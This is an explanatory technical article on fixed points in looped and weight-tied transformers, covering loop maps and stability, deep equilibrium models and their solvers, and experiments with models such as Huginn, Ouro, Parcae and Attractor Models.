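# Fixed points in looped, weight-tied and recurrent-depth transformers

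## Looped transformers and what a fixed point is

A looped transformer is a neural network that passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes its input once through a stack of layers with separate weights. As a looped transformer applies its block repeatedly, the state may settle at a fixed point, which is a value that the block returns unchanged. The state may also cycle among several values or keep changing for as long as the loop runs.

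Researchers build loops mainly to gain depth without adding weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn-0125, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Four of those layers repeat, and at 32 repetitions the computation is 132 layers deep. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, report that their two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. A user of Huginn can also choose the number of loops after training, to use more computation on a harder question. Whether the extra loops help depends on where they move the state.

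### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in Ouro and 5,280 in Huginn, and the model's layers revise these vectors. The first half of a layer, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, transforms those tokens' vectors with a learned matrix, and returns their weighted sum. The second half is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately.

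Each half adds its result to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* that all layers write into the same stream and therefore operate in a shared space, which is why a block can be looped, taking its own output as its next input.

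Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. Some designs normalize only the copy of the residual stream that goes into attention or the feed-forward network, so the stream itself can grow without limit. Others also normalize the sum of the stream and the output of attention or the feed-forward network, which keeps the stream bounded.

### The loop map

Weight tying means using the same weights at several depths of a network. Zhu and colleagues describe an ordinary language model as an embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, followed by a stack of L layers and an output head. Their looped model applies the whole stack t times between the embedding and the output head, and with t = 1 it is the same as the ordinary model. Each application of a layer counts as one virtual layer, so 4 layers looped 8 times make 32 virtual layers.

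Huginn loops only its middle. Geiping and colleagues call the layers before the loop the prelude, those inside it the core and those after it the coda. The prelude runs once and turns the tokens into an encoded input e, one vector per token. The state h starts as random noise. The core takes h and e and returns a new state, as many times as the user likes, and the coda converts the last state into probabilities for the next token. One pass through the core is the loop map:

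h' = F(h, e)

Feeding e into the block at every loop is called input injection, or recall in some papers. Huginn concatenates the state and e, and a learned matrix projects the result back to the normal width before the first core layer. Geiping and colleagues justify injection by comparing it to gradient descent, which minimizes a function by small repeated steps. Every step needs the data, and a procedure that received the data only at the start could not solve a problem that depends on them. Some models have no injection, so their map is h' = F(h) and the text enters only as the starting state.

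The state consists of the vectors for all tokens together. Attention mixes information between them, so one token's vector can keep changing because an earlier token's vector has not settled.

### Why an ordinary transformer has no fixed point

An ordinary transformer has no single F to iterate because each layer has its own weights. Its forward pass applies F₁, then F₂, and so on up to the last layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes it as a fixed stack of untied layers that information crosses exactly once.

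Suppose three layers act on a single number h: the first computes 0.5·h + 3, the second −h + 3, and the third h + 3. A state that starts at 0 becomes 3, then 0, then 3. The first layer would leave 6 unchanged and the second would leave 1.5 unchanged, but the third changes every value, so no value stays the same through all three. Even if one layer returned a state unchanged, the next would apply different weights to it. In a deep ordinary model, the vectors may well change little from one late layer to the next, but each small update comes from a different function, so we can't infer what any one layer would do if it ran again.

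Someone could feed the final vectors of an ordinary stack back into its first layer, because the layers share a residual stream, but this would create a new, looped model, and any fixed point would belong to that model. Text generation also runs the network repeatedly, once per new token, but the input grows with every run, and the repetition is over the text instead of over depth.

A weaker relation holds in the other direction. Wang and Reid cite an observation by Gurnee and colleagues that an untied stack can emulate a recurrent network for as many steps as the stack has layers, because a recurrent network is the special case in which the layers' weights are equal.

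### One line of arithmetic

Almost every behaviour that matters later already occurs when the state is a single number and the loop map is

h' = a·h + b·e, with e = 3.

Suppose each loop applies F(h, e) = a·h + b·e, with a = 0.5, b = 1 and e = 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on towards 6. Applying the map at 6 gives 0.5·6 + 3 = 6, so 6 is the fixed point, the state h* with F(h*, e) = h*. The distance to it halves with every loop (6, 3, 1.5, 0.75), so the state gets arbitrarily close. Solving h* = a·h* + b·e gives the same value, h* = b·e / (1 − a) = 6, without running the loop. Deep equilibrium models do something similar at scale by solving for the fixed point.

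The starting value doesn't affect the final state here. From 100, the state goes to 53, 29.5 and 17.75, again approaching 6. Reaching the same final state from different starting states, for the same input, is called path independence. This map is also a contraction, which means that each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a constant less than 1, here one half.

With a = 1, the state goes 0, 3, 6, 9 and keeps drifting upward. There is no fixed point, because no number equals itself plus 3. With a = −1, the state alternates between 0 and 3. This is an orbit, a trajectory that keeps circulating without settling. The map does have a fixed point at 1.5, and a state that starts there stays there, but a state that starts anywhere else never reaches it. For example, a state that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and 2, always at the same distance from 1.5, so the fixed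 point neither attracts nor repels.

If b = 0 and a = 0.5, a state that starts at 8 goes to 4, 2, 1 and on towards 0, whether e is 3 or 300. The loop converges but loses the input. Convergence alone is therefore no sign of useful computation, because the fixed point also has to depend on e.

It can be hard to tell from measurements whether a map has a fixed point. With a = 0.99 and b = 1, the first states are 0, 3, 5.97 and 8.91, almost the same as the drifting 0, 3, 6, 9. This map has a stable fixed point at 300, but after 50 loops the state has only reached about 118. Over a few dozen loops, its trajectory is a slider, which means that it keeps moving slowly in one direction over the loops observed. A slow point is a state that the map moves very little but does not leave exactly fixed. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, every state is a slow point and none is a fixed point.

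### Stability with more than one number

A fixed point is stable if states that start near it converge to it, and unstable if some nearby states move away. With a = 2 and b = 1, the fixed point is −3. A state at −2.9 moves to −2.8, −2.6 and −2.2, doubling its distance from the fixed point each time. In one dimension, a fixed point is stable if the derivative of the map, which is a here, has an absolute value below 1, and unstable if the absolute value is above 1.

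A real model's state has thousands of coordinates per token, so the Jacobian matrix takes the place of the derivative. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the new state changes with coordinate j of the old one. The matrix stretches, shrinks or flips some directions without turning them, and the factor for such a direction is its eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case the matrix also rotates the state, and the absolute value still gives the growth per loop. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. If the spectral radius of the Jacobian at a fixed point is below 1, nearby states converge to that point. If it is above 1, states move away from the point along at least one direction. If it is exactly 1 and the map is nonlinear, the Jacobian alone does not determine whether nearby states converge.

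A saddle is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. For example, using the earlier map with a = 0.5 for the first coordinate and a = 2 for the second gives a saddle at (6, −3). From (0, −2.9), the state goes to (3, −2.8), (4.5, −2.6), (5.25, −2.2) and (5.63, −1.4). It gets closer to the fixed point for three loops, then moves away from the fourth loop on because the second coordinate keeps moving away from −3.

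A spectral radius below 1 is a weaker condition than contraction, because a displacement from the fixed point can grow before it shrinks. For example, suppose each loop maps a displacement (a, b) to (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a displacement of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5) after one loop and only later shrinks toward zero.

*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) uses the many-dimensional version of the worked example to study trained models. It writes the loop as h' = A·h + B·e + R(h, e), where A and B are matrices and R holds everything nonlinear, including attention and the feed-forward networks. Without R, the loop is stable when the spectral radius of A is below 1, marginally stable at 1 and unstable above it. The full Jacobian also includes the derivative of R, so a spectral radius below 1 for A does not by itself prove that the whole loop settles.

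A nonlinear map can have several fixed points. We can see this by returning to the example with a = 2 and b = 1 and capping the result to the range from −9 to 9, a crude stand-in for normalization. From −2 the state goes to −1, 1, 5 and then 9, where it stays. From −4 it goes to −5, −7 and then −9, where it also stays. The map now has two stable fixed points, 9 and −9, with the unstable one at −3 between them. The set of starting states that lead to a given fixed point is its basin of attraction. Here the basins of 9 and −9 are the states above and below −3, respectively. Every trajectory converges, but the map is not path independent, because the fixed point it reaches depends on the starting state.

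When a core with several layers reaches a fixed point, each layer's output stays the same from loop to loop, though different layers can have different outputs. Suppose h' = 0.5·h + 3 is split into a layer that halves the state and a layer that adds 3. At the fixed point, the state enters as 6, leaves the first layer as 3 and leaves the second as 6. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cyclic fixed point and proves that it follows whenever the block as a whole has a fixed point. The proof is that if the full block returns X unchanged, then the first layer's output on X is a fixed point of the same layers run in rotated order, starting from the second. A cyclic fixed point is easy to confuse with an orbit, in which the output of a given layer keeps changing from loop to loop.

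### The Universal Transformer, a hard case

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known early looped transformer, which does not quite fit these definitions. The model repeatedly applies a single weight-tied block, made of self-attention and a transition function, to all positions of a text. It is clearly looped in the broad usage of Wang and Reid, who count any transformer that applies a weight-tied block more than once. Dehghani and colleagues themselves describe it as equivalent to a multi-layer transformer with the same parameters in every layer when the number of steps is fixed.

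Before each step, however, the model adds a signal Pᵗ to the state. Each entry of the signal is the sum of two sine or cosine waves, one depending on the token's position and the other on the step number t. The update is therefore G(h + Pᵗ), so the map from old state to new state differs at each step even though G stays the same. This detail is easy to miss. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), for example, writes the update without the signal and mentions the signal in a sentence afterwards.

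In the worked example, h' = 0.5·(h + p) + 3, where p alternates between 1 and −1. Repeating only the odd steps would bring the state to 7, and repeating only the even steps would bring it to 5. With both, the state ends up alternating between 6⅓ and 5⅔. Someone who did not know about p would record an orbit, although the map without the signal has a stable fixed point at 6. Including the step number in the state would restore a single map, but the step number grows forever, so the enlarged state can never repeat. Only a block that cancelled or ignored the signal could keep its state constant, and the fastest wave in the signal changes by as much as 0.96 from one step to the next.

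Geiping and colleagues tried giving the core the current step as an input. They found that this "interacts badly with path independence" and produced models that could not extrapolate. Huginn's core has no such input.

The Universal Transformer also has an optional stopping rule, called adaptive halting, that can look like convergence. Dehghani and colleagues took it from earlier work by Graves on recurrent networks. At each step, a small learned unit computes a halting probability for each token, and the model adds these probabilities up across steps. Once a token's total crosses a threshold, the token halts, and the model copies its state forward until all tokens have halted or the model reaches the step limit. The published code differs slightly. It freezes an output that blends the token's states so far, but still passes the halted token's underlying state through the block.

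The halting rule doesn't measure how far the state moves. Suppose the halting probability is 0.4 at every step and the threshold is 0.99, so the token halts at step 3. In the drifting example (a = 1), the state freezes at 9 and is logged as 9 at every later step, even though F(9) = 12. In the converging example (a = 0.5), the state freezes at 5.25, short of the fixed point at 6. In both examples the state repeats only because the program stopped updating it. Neither value is a fixed point, because applying F again would change it.

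The number of steps a model takes before halting can still reflect difficulty. On bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks about short stories, Dehghani and colleagues found an average of 2.3 steps per token for questions that need one supporting fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. This pattern can fail on problems outside the training range. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports a Universal Transformer with adaptive halting that took barely more steps as such problems required more depth. On graph reachability, where the model must decide whether a chain of links connects two nodes, its accuracy fell to chance from 8 links onward. The stopping point also depends on a training penalty for extra steps, and *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) lists sensitivity to that penalty as a weakness of the method.

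Ouro uses a newer, similar mechanism. A learned gate gives an exit probability after each loop, and the model can stop once the accumulated probability crosses a chosen level. In a second training stage, Zhu and colleagues train the gate to continue when another loop lowers the prediction error by more than about 0.005 and to exit otherwise. Unlike the older rule, this ties stopping to progress on the answer, but it still does not test whether the state has stopped changing. The decoded answer may stay the same while the state keeps changing. Convergence time is the first loop after which the decoded answer no longer changes.

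### Four trained models

Most of the evidence on large models comes from four designs, which Blayney and colleagues compare directly. Huginn and Ouro were trained with loops from the start. McLeish and colleagues converted existing models. For example, they removed two layers from Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary transformer by Meta, arranged the remaining fourteen as prelude, core and coda, and continued training with loops. Parcae, by Prairie and colleagues, loops the middle third of its layers and constrains the matrix A to have a spectral radius below 1.

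| Model | Layers that loop | Layers that run once | Loops in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 2 before, 2 after | random, mean 32 | yes |
| Ouro (1.4B and 2.6B) | all 24 or all 48 | none | 8 in the first stage, then 4 | no |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 4 before, 4 after | random, mean 4, 8, 16 or 32 by version | yes |
| Parcae | 2, 4 or 6 by model size | as many before and as many after | random, mean 8 | yes, after normalization |

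Training with random loop counts exposes a model to many stopping points. Ouro was instead trained with a set number of loops, which Zhu and colleagues cut from 8 to 4 after sudden jumps in the training loss. As in the worked example with b = 0, the text enters Ouro's loop only through the starting state. If every starting state converged to the same fixed point, the model would give the same output for every text. A loop without input injection can retain information about its input only if it has many fixed points or stops before it converges.

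## Deep equilibrium models, which solve for the fixed point

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a weight-tied network whose output is, by definition, the fixed point of its loop map. A user of Huginn picks a number of loops and takes whatever state the last one returns. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, instead define the output as the state h* that solves

h* = F(h*, e)

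"Deep Equilibrium Models" reports that the states of several weight-tied networks changed less and less with each further layer. If the states approach a limit, a program can solve for that limit directly, and looping is only one way of finding it.

### Finding the fixed point

Let g(h) = F(h, e) − h, the change one more loop would make to the state. A fixed point is a root of g, a state where g is zero. The 2019 model finds it with Broyden's method, a root-finder that uses its past steps to estimate how g changes with h.

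The earlier map h' = 0.5·h + 3, for which g(h) = 3 − 0.5·h, illustrates the procedure. The solver keeps an estimate B of how much h changes per unit change in g, and each step replaces h with h − B·g(h). It starts with h = 0 and B = −1. Since g(0) = 3, the first step moves h to 3, as one loop would. Now g(3) = 1.5, so increasing h by 3 changed g by −1.5, and the solver resets B to 3 / (−1.5) = −2. The second step moves h to 3 + 2·1.5 = 6, and a third evaluation confirms that this is the fixed point, since g(6) = 0. Plain looping reaches only 5.25 with three evaluations of F.

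The same two steps work on the other maps h' = a·h + 3 from the worked example:

| a | Fixed point | Looping from 0 | Broyden's method from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3, 4.5, 5.25, … | 3, 6 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3, 5.97, 8.91, … | 3, 300 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 3, 0, 3, … | 3, 1.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 3, 9, 21, … | 3, −3 |
| 1 | none | 3, 6, 9, … | 3, then a division by zero |

Two steps are enough because g is a straight line in all of these maps. In a transformer g is curved, so each estimate of its slope is approximate and the solver needs more steps. The state also holds the vectors of all tokens, and B becomes a matrix that starts as minus the identity. After each step, the solver uses the change in g along one direction to correct B, with an update that takes little computation and avoids inverting a large matrix. It stops when g is small enough or it reaches a step limit.

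### The gradient at the fixed point

Training requires the derivative of h* with respect to the weights θ. A program could trace this derivative back through every solver step, but the fixed-point equation makes that unnecessary. When the weights change slightly, both sides of h* = F(h*, e) must change by the same amount. The right side changes directly through the weights and also through h*:

dh*/dθ = J · dh*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ

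where J is the Jacobian of F at h*. Collecting the terms in dh*/dθ gives

dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix. This is the implicit function theorem applied to the loop. It requires that I − J have an inverse, which fails only if 1 is an eigenvalue of J.

We can check the formula by treating a as the weight in h' = a·h + 3. At a = 0.5, the derivative of F with respect to a is h* = 6, and J is 0.5, so the formula gives 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12. Differentiating h* = 3 / (1 − a) directly gives 3 / (1 − a)², which is also 12 at a = 0.5. The formula does not depend on how the solver found h*, so it also holds at a = 2, where no loop converges to the fixed point.

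If v is the gradient of the training loss with respect to h*, the program solves u = Jᵀu + v for u and then multiplies u by ∂F/∂θ. Each product Jᵀu takes one backward pass through a single application of the block, so the program doesn't have to build J or invert a matrix.

Memory use therefore does not grow with depth. Ordinary backpropagation through 30 loops has to store the intermediate values of all 30, while the implicit gradient needs only h*, the input and the weights. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) states that unrolling K iterations takes memory proportional to K, while the implicit solve takes a constant amount. However, the solver also uses memory, because Broyden's method stores its corrections to B during inference as well as training.

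In 2019 the main appeal of DEQs was this memory saving. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a DEQ with 172 million parameters reached a perplexity of 24.2 using 2.7 GB of memory, while an ordinary 16-layer transformer of similar size reached 24.3 using 8.5 GB. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

### What guarantees a solution

The definition doesn't ensure that h* exists or is unique. The standard guarantee is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies if F maps some closed region of states into itself and is a contraction there, meaning it multiplies every distance by at most some L < 1. Each loop then moves the state at most L times as far as the previous one did, so the total distance is finite and the state converges to a fixed point. The region can't contain two fixed points, because F would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction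 must shrink it.

Trained transformers need not satisfy this condition. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, rely on it to prove that their model has a solution, and warn that it may fail for an arbitrary trained block. Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, derives an upper bound on how much one attention head can stretch differences between states. The bound grows as attention concentrates on fewer tokens, so the guarantee can fail when attention is sharply focused. Lam's model is tiny, with a single head and eight-dimensional vectors.

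Another approach is to constrain the weights so that a unique fixed point is guaranteed. In *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, Winston and Kolter (2020) study layers of the form h' = σ(W·h + U·e + c), where W and U are weight matrices, c is a constant vector and σ is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that exactly one fixed point exists if the symmetric part of I − W has no eigenvalue below some m > 0. They write W as (1 − m)·I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ, which satisfies this condition for any matrices A and B, and train A and B instead of training W directly.

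This condition is much weaker than contraction. In one dimension it only requires W to be at most 1 − m, so W = −5 is allowed. The map h' = ReLU(−5·h + 3) has a single fixed point at 0.5, but a loop that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 3 forever. Winston and Kolter therefore use solvers that provably converge. The simplest one moves the state only part of the way to h' at each step. With a step of one tenth, the state goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.42 and 0.468, approaching 0.5.

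Researchers still study these designs in papers such as *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026), which builds on the same guarantee. But the theorem covers only layers in which a single matrix acts on the state, so it does not cover attention.

### Slow solvers and unstable training

Without a guarantee, DEQs became harder to solve as they trained. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, report that the solver could need more than three times as many steps at the end of training as at the beginning. They suggest that training for accuracy favors maps that take longer to solve because these act like deeper networks. Their DEQ transformer took 3.1 times as long to train as an ordinary 18-layer transformer.

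A step limit caps computation but makes the gradient less accurate. The formula with (I − J)⁻¹ is exact only at a fixed point, and a solver that stops early evaluates it at a different point. With fewer than 20 evaluations of F per solve, training often diverged. Small design changes could also cause divergence. Moving the normalization away from the end of the layer made training diverge after about 25,000 steps.

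Their remedy is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes the size of J at the fixed point. This penalty is the sum of J's squared entries, and its square root is never less than the spectral radius. J has about 110,000 rows for each text in a batch, so they estimate the sum by multiplying J by one random vector. The penalty cut the evaluations from 30 to 12 and the training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of the ordinary transformer. Perplexity rose from 24.0 to 24.9, compared with 29.2 for the unpenalized model stopped after 12 evaluations. The penalty also stabilized the design that had diverged, but Bai and colleagues say that it only alleviates the growing instability and that too strong a penalty hurts accuracy.

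These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the language models had around 100 million parameters and were compared with transformers of the time. The case for solvers also weakened when *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that, on vision tasks, weight-tied networks without a solver could be more accurate than DEQs and use less computation.

### Solved for, approached or never visited

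A looped model can "have a fixed point" in several senses. In a DEQ, a solver finds the fixed point to within a tolerance, and the model outputs that state whether or not looping would have reached it.

A model that runs a set number of loops can only approach a fixed point. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad describe such a model as a solver that stops early. If F is a contraction with factor L, T loops leave at most Lᵀ of the initial distance to the fixed point. With L = 0.5, five loops leave at most about 3% of that distance, but with L = 0.9 they may leave 59%, and even 32 loops may leave about 3%.

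A fixed point can also exist without the loop ever going near it, like the one at −3 when a = 2. In the 2019 experiments, a deep weight-tied transformer also tended to oscillate around its fixed point after 12 epochs of training, while Broyden's method converged in the corresponding DEQ. So finding a fixed point with a root-finder does not show that a looped model's own computation ends there. A researcher would also have to check that the point is stable and that the model's actual starting states lie in its basin.

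### Attractor Models

In May 2026, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad returned to solving for the fixed point, but from a better starting state. Their Attractor Model first runs an ordinary transformer, the backbone, whose output y₀ can already be decoded into a prediction. The model then refines y₀ by solving y* = F(y*, y₀), where F is a small module of one or two layers. The solver, Anderson acceleration, extrapolates from the last few states and stops once another application of F would barely change the state. Unlike Ouro's exit gate, this rule tests whether the state has settled.

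The starting state matters a great deal. In tests of models with 60 million parameters, the solver converged for 99.7% of tokens when it started from y₀ and for 71.3% when it started from zero. The Attractor Model had a perplexity of 34.1 and needed 8.4 solver steps on average, while a conventional DEQ of the same size had a perplexity of 42.2 and needed 14.6 steps. Input injection was just as important, since only 12.4% of tokens converged when y₀ was used only as the starting state.

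To compute the gradient, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad mostly replace (I − J)⁻¹ with I, which means backpropagating through one application of F. In the small model, the full calculation improved perplexity by only 0.14 and used 4.8 times as much memory. However, their settings for the largest model list the full calculation.

That model, with 770 million parameters, reached a validation perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Across model sizes, training it took 25 to 31% less computation than training Parcae. An ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and twice the training data reached a slightly better perplexity of 11.95, but scored worse on the main average of downstream tasks.

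It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the fixed point. After training, y₀ was so close to y* that decoding y₀ directly, without the solver, gave nearly the same quality. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization and argue that the solver acts as a teacher for the backbone during training. But in their published settings, the largest Attractor Model has 37 layers, while the ordinary transformer has 18 layers of the same width. The deeper backbone may account for part of the gain, and training it alone would be a fair test.

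Their explanation of why training is stable is also incomplete. They argue that (I − J)⁻¹ grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, so the gradient blows up before training can make the loop unstable. But replacing the inverse with I removes this barrier, and the early DEQs became less stable even though they used the inverse. Starting near the solution seems a more likely reason for the stability.

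The Attractor Model also works on puzzles without a backbone. A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of hard Sudokus and 93.1% of hard mazes. TRM, a small recursive network by Jolicoeur-Martineau, scored 0% at that size. At 7 million parameters, TRM did better on the Sudokus, solving 74.7% to the Attractor Model's 54.3%.

### What nearness to a fixed point saves

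A model that loops in the usual way can also benefit from a fixed point, because once the state barely changes between loops, the last state can replace all the earlier ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make models built like Huginn more efficient, with up to 1.6 billion parameters and about five loops.

In training, it means that the program can backpropagate through only the last few loops. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse in the gradient formula is a sum:

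(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

At a fixed point, backpropagating through the last b loops gives the first b terms. In the worked example, the terms contribute 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on to the full derivative of 12, so four loops give 11.25. In a model with 400 million parameters, backpropagating through four or more loops came within 1% of the perplexity of full backpropagation, while using a single loop made perplexity 15% higher. This method works early in training, before any fixed point exists, because it computes the exact gradient for the last b loops with the earlier state held constant. When Huang and colleagues instead used only the Jacobian at the last state from the start of training, training collapsed at every learning rate they tried.

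Text generation offers a larger saving. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, a transformer caches a key and a value vector for each token in every attention layer. A looped model normally stores a separate set of these vectors each time a layer runs. With one layer before the loop, two inside it and one after, five loops require 12 sets. If the states have nearly settled, the sets from different loops are almost the same, so the model can keep only each layer's last set, four in total.

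This worked in models trained with a varying number of loops, raising perplexity by at most 0.85%. It failed in a model always trained with five loops, whose accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 50.6% to 21.2%. The best model trained with a varying number of loops scored 52.9% on the same problems with the small cache and 47.4% with the full one.

"Fixed point" is a loose term here. Huang and colleagues ran two 100-million-parameter models for up to 1,024 loops and applied a strict convergence test to the states. The median text took 114 loops to pass in one model and about 150 in the other, and roughly a third of the 304 texts never passed. So most states have not converged after the five loops used in practice, though they are close enough for the cache to work.

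Reinforcement learning usually runs the loops twice, once to generate answers and again to compute gradients from their scores. Huang and colleagues save the last state from generation, apply the block to it once, and use the result to build the first few terms of the sum. Each gradient computation took 1.39 seconds instead of 2.77. Accuracy on the math problems rose from 40.6% to 61.7%. Full backpropagation reached 63.2%, a difference within the variation they saw between runs. The total speedup is less than twofold because generating the answers still takes most of the time.

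They also trained a small network without a loop to predict the last state when the model reads a prompt. It made reading long prompts up to 1.79 times as fast. The loss in average accuracy grew with model size, from 1.0 point in the smallest model to 4.5 points in the largest.

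## What makes a loop settle

Some looped transformers come close to a fixed point within a few loops, and others drift for as long as they run. Much of the difference comes from how the block combines the old state h with the encoded input e, and where it normalizes the result. Prairie and colleagues use the update h' = A·h + B·e + R(h, e), which separates the old state's direct path to the next loop, A·h, from what attention and the feed-forward networks add, R(h, e).

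### How much of the old state survives

Without injection, A is the identity matrix, because the residual stream carries the old state through unchanged and the layers only add to it. Every eigenvalue of the identity is 1, so the linear part is marginally stable, like the worked example with a = 1. The loop settles only if the layers' additions shrink to zero or cancel.

Some injection methods change A. Some models add e to the state before the first core layer, which leaves A as the identity. Huginn multiplies the concatenated h and e by a learned matrix. The left half acts on h and the right half on e, and the residual stream carries their sum through the block. The left half is therefore A, and training can give it any spectral radius, including one above 1.

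Parcae rules this out by construction. Its A is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state has its own factor, and these factors are the eigenvalues:

Aᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ · exp(λᵢ))

Training adjusts λᵢ and a positive step size Δᵢ. Since exp(λᵢ) is always positive, the factor stays strictly between 0 and 1 throughout training. With Δᵢ = 1, for example, the factor is 0.37 when λᵢ = 0 and 0.95 when λᵢ = −3.

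When Prairie and colleagues left the matrix A unconstrained, its spectral radius reached 1 or more in the training runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in those that converged. The unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest of five learning rates, 0.0002. With a normalized residual stream, it also trained at 0.0004. Parcae trained at all five rates, up to 0.001.

In a model with 140 million parameters, constraining A was enough to turn a diverging run into one that reached a validation loss of 2.97 at eight loops. This suggests that the correlation arose because a large A causes divergence, rather than because some other failure inflates A. The same model was useless after a single loop, with a loss of 8.99. Drawing a separate loop count for each text in a batch reduced the single-loop loss to 3.38. Normalizing e improved both losses slightly and removed loss spikes that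 appeared late in larger runs, after about 170,000 steps.

The loss doesn't always reveal an unstable A. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) reproduced the failure in a tiny character-level model with a single unconstrained factor. At the highest learning rate, the factor reached 1.84 and the state grew to a length of nearly 10,000. The loss stayed finite because the model normalizes the last state before decoding it.

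### What input injection adds

A loop can converge and still lose its input, as the worked example did with b = 0. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves that every loop without injection has a version of this problem. For almost all weight settings, such a loop has only countably many fixed points, each isolated from the others. If normalization confines the state to a bounded region, the number is finite.

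Fixed points are normally separate instead of forming a continuous family because F(h) = h has as many equations as h has coordinates. Exceptions are fragile. For example, h' = h leaves every number fixed, but h' = 1.001·h leaves only 0 fixed. The proof assumes that the block is smooth and that, at any fixed point, small changes to the state and the weights together can move F(h) − h in every direction. Labovich considers this assumption mild but does not prove it for transformers.

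The text can then influence the final state only by determining which basin of attraction the starting state falls in. Even so, a finite list of fixed points could in principle include every possible Sudoku solution, because there are finitely many.

Learning to choose among fixed points is harder. In the loop h' = 0.5·h, raising the starting state by 1 raises the state by 0.5 after one iteration, 0.25 after two and almost nothing after ten. Labovich proves that this sensitivity to the starting state shrinks exponentially whenever a loop without injection converges to a stable fixed point. Training then gets almost no signal about how the answer should change with the input. A spectral radius above 1 doesn't help, because the loop would practically never reach the fixed point. At exactly 1, convergence is slow and the gradient for the weights can explode. All of this applies to loops that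 run for many more iterations than the four Ouro uses.

With injection, the fixed-point equation F(h*, e) = h* itself depends on the text, so h* can move smoothly as e changes. Its sensitivity is

dh*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂e

which contains the same inverse as the gradient of a deep equilibrium model. In the loop h' = 0.5·h + e, raising e by 1 raises the state by 1 after one loop, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, approaching 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. The loop still forgets its starting state, but it receives the text again every time. A fixed point can therefore attract nearby states and depend on the input at once.

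Where the injection happens also matters. Labovich uses the term external recall for designs like Huginn's, where a mixture of h and e replaces the residual stream at the start of the block. In internal recall, only attention and the feed-forward network read the mixture, and the old state stays on the stream.

Suppose the state is a single number, w is the weight on the old state in the mixture, and the block has one sublayer whose output changes by j per unit change in its input. The derivative of the loop map is w·(1 + j) for external recall and 1 + w·j for internal recall. With w = 0.5, the external loop is stable for j between −3 and 1, and the internal loop for j between −4 and 0. If the sublayer does very little, so that j is near 0, the external loop is well inside its stable range but the internal loop is at the edge of its own.

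Labovich checked for convergence in small Sudoku models that did not normalize the residual stream. The state converged in 16 of 20 trials with external recall and in none with internal recall. Both kinds of model received the input at every loop, so the stabilizing effect of injection seems to come more from replacing the identity with a matrix that can shrink the old state than from the presence of the input.

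### Chess, Sudoku and prefix sums

To see whether these properties matter for accuracy, Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers with about a million parameters on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. Training used up to 30 loops and testing used 500, enough for a drifting state to move far from the model's answer.

The chess models had to find the best move in puzzles rated below 1,600 in training and between 1,600 and 2,000 in the test. For Sudoku, difficulty was the number of times a solver program had to backtrack. In the prefix-sum task, the model reads a string of bits and reports at every position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The strings had 32 bits in training and 512 in the test. An answer counted only if every part was correct.

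Some of the models used outer normalization, which either rescales the residual stream after each sublayer or replaces the addition with a learned gate. The table gives each design's best accuracy on the hard problems, averaged over ten training runs.

| Design | Chess | Sudoku | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without injection | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Loop with injection | 36.8% | 21.3% | 95.6% |
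| Loop with injection and outer normalization | 41.3% | 34.7% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary transformer, 15 layers | 40.5% | 0.2% | not compared |

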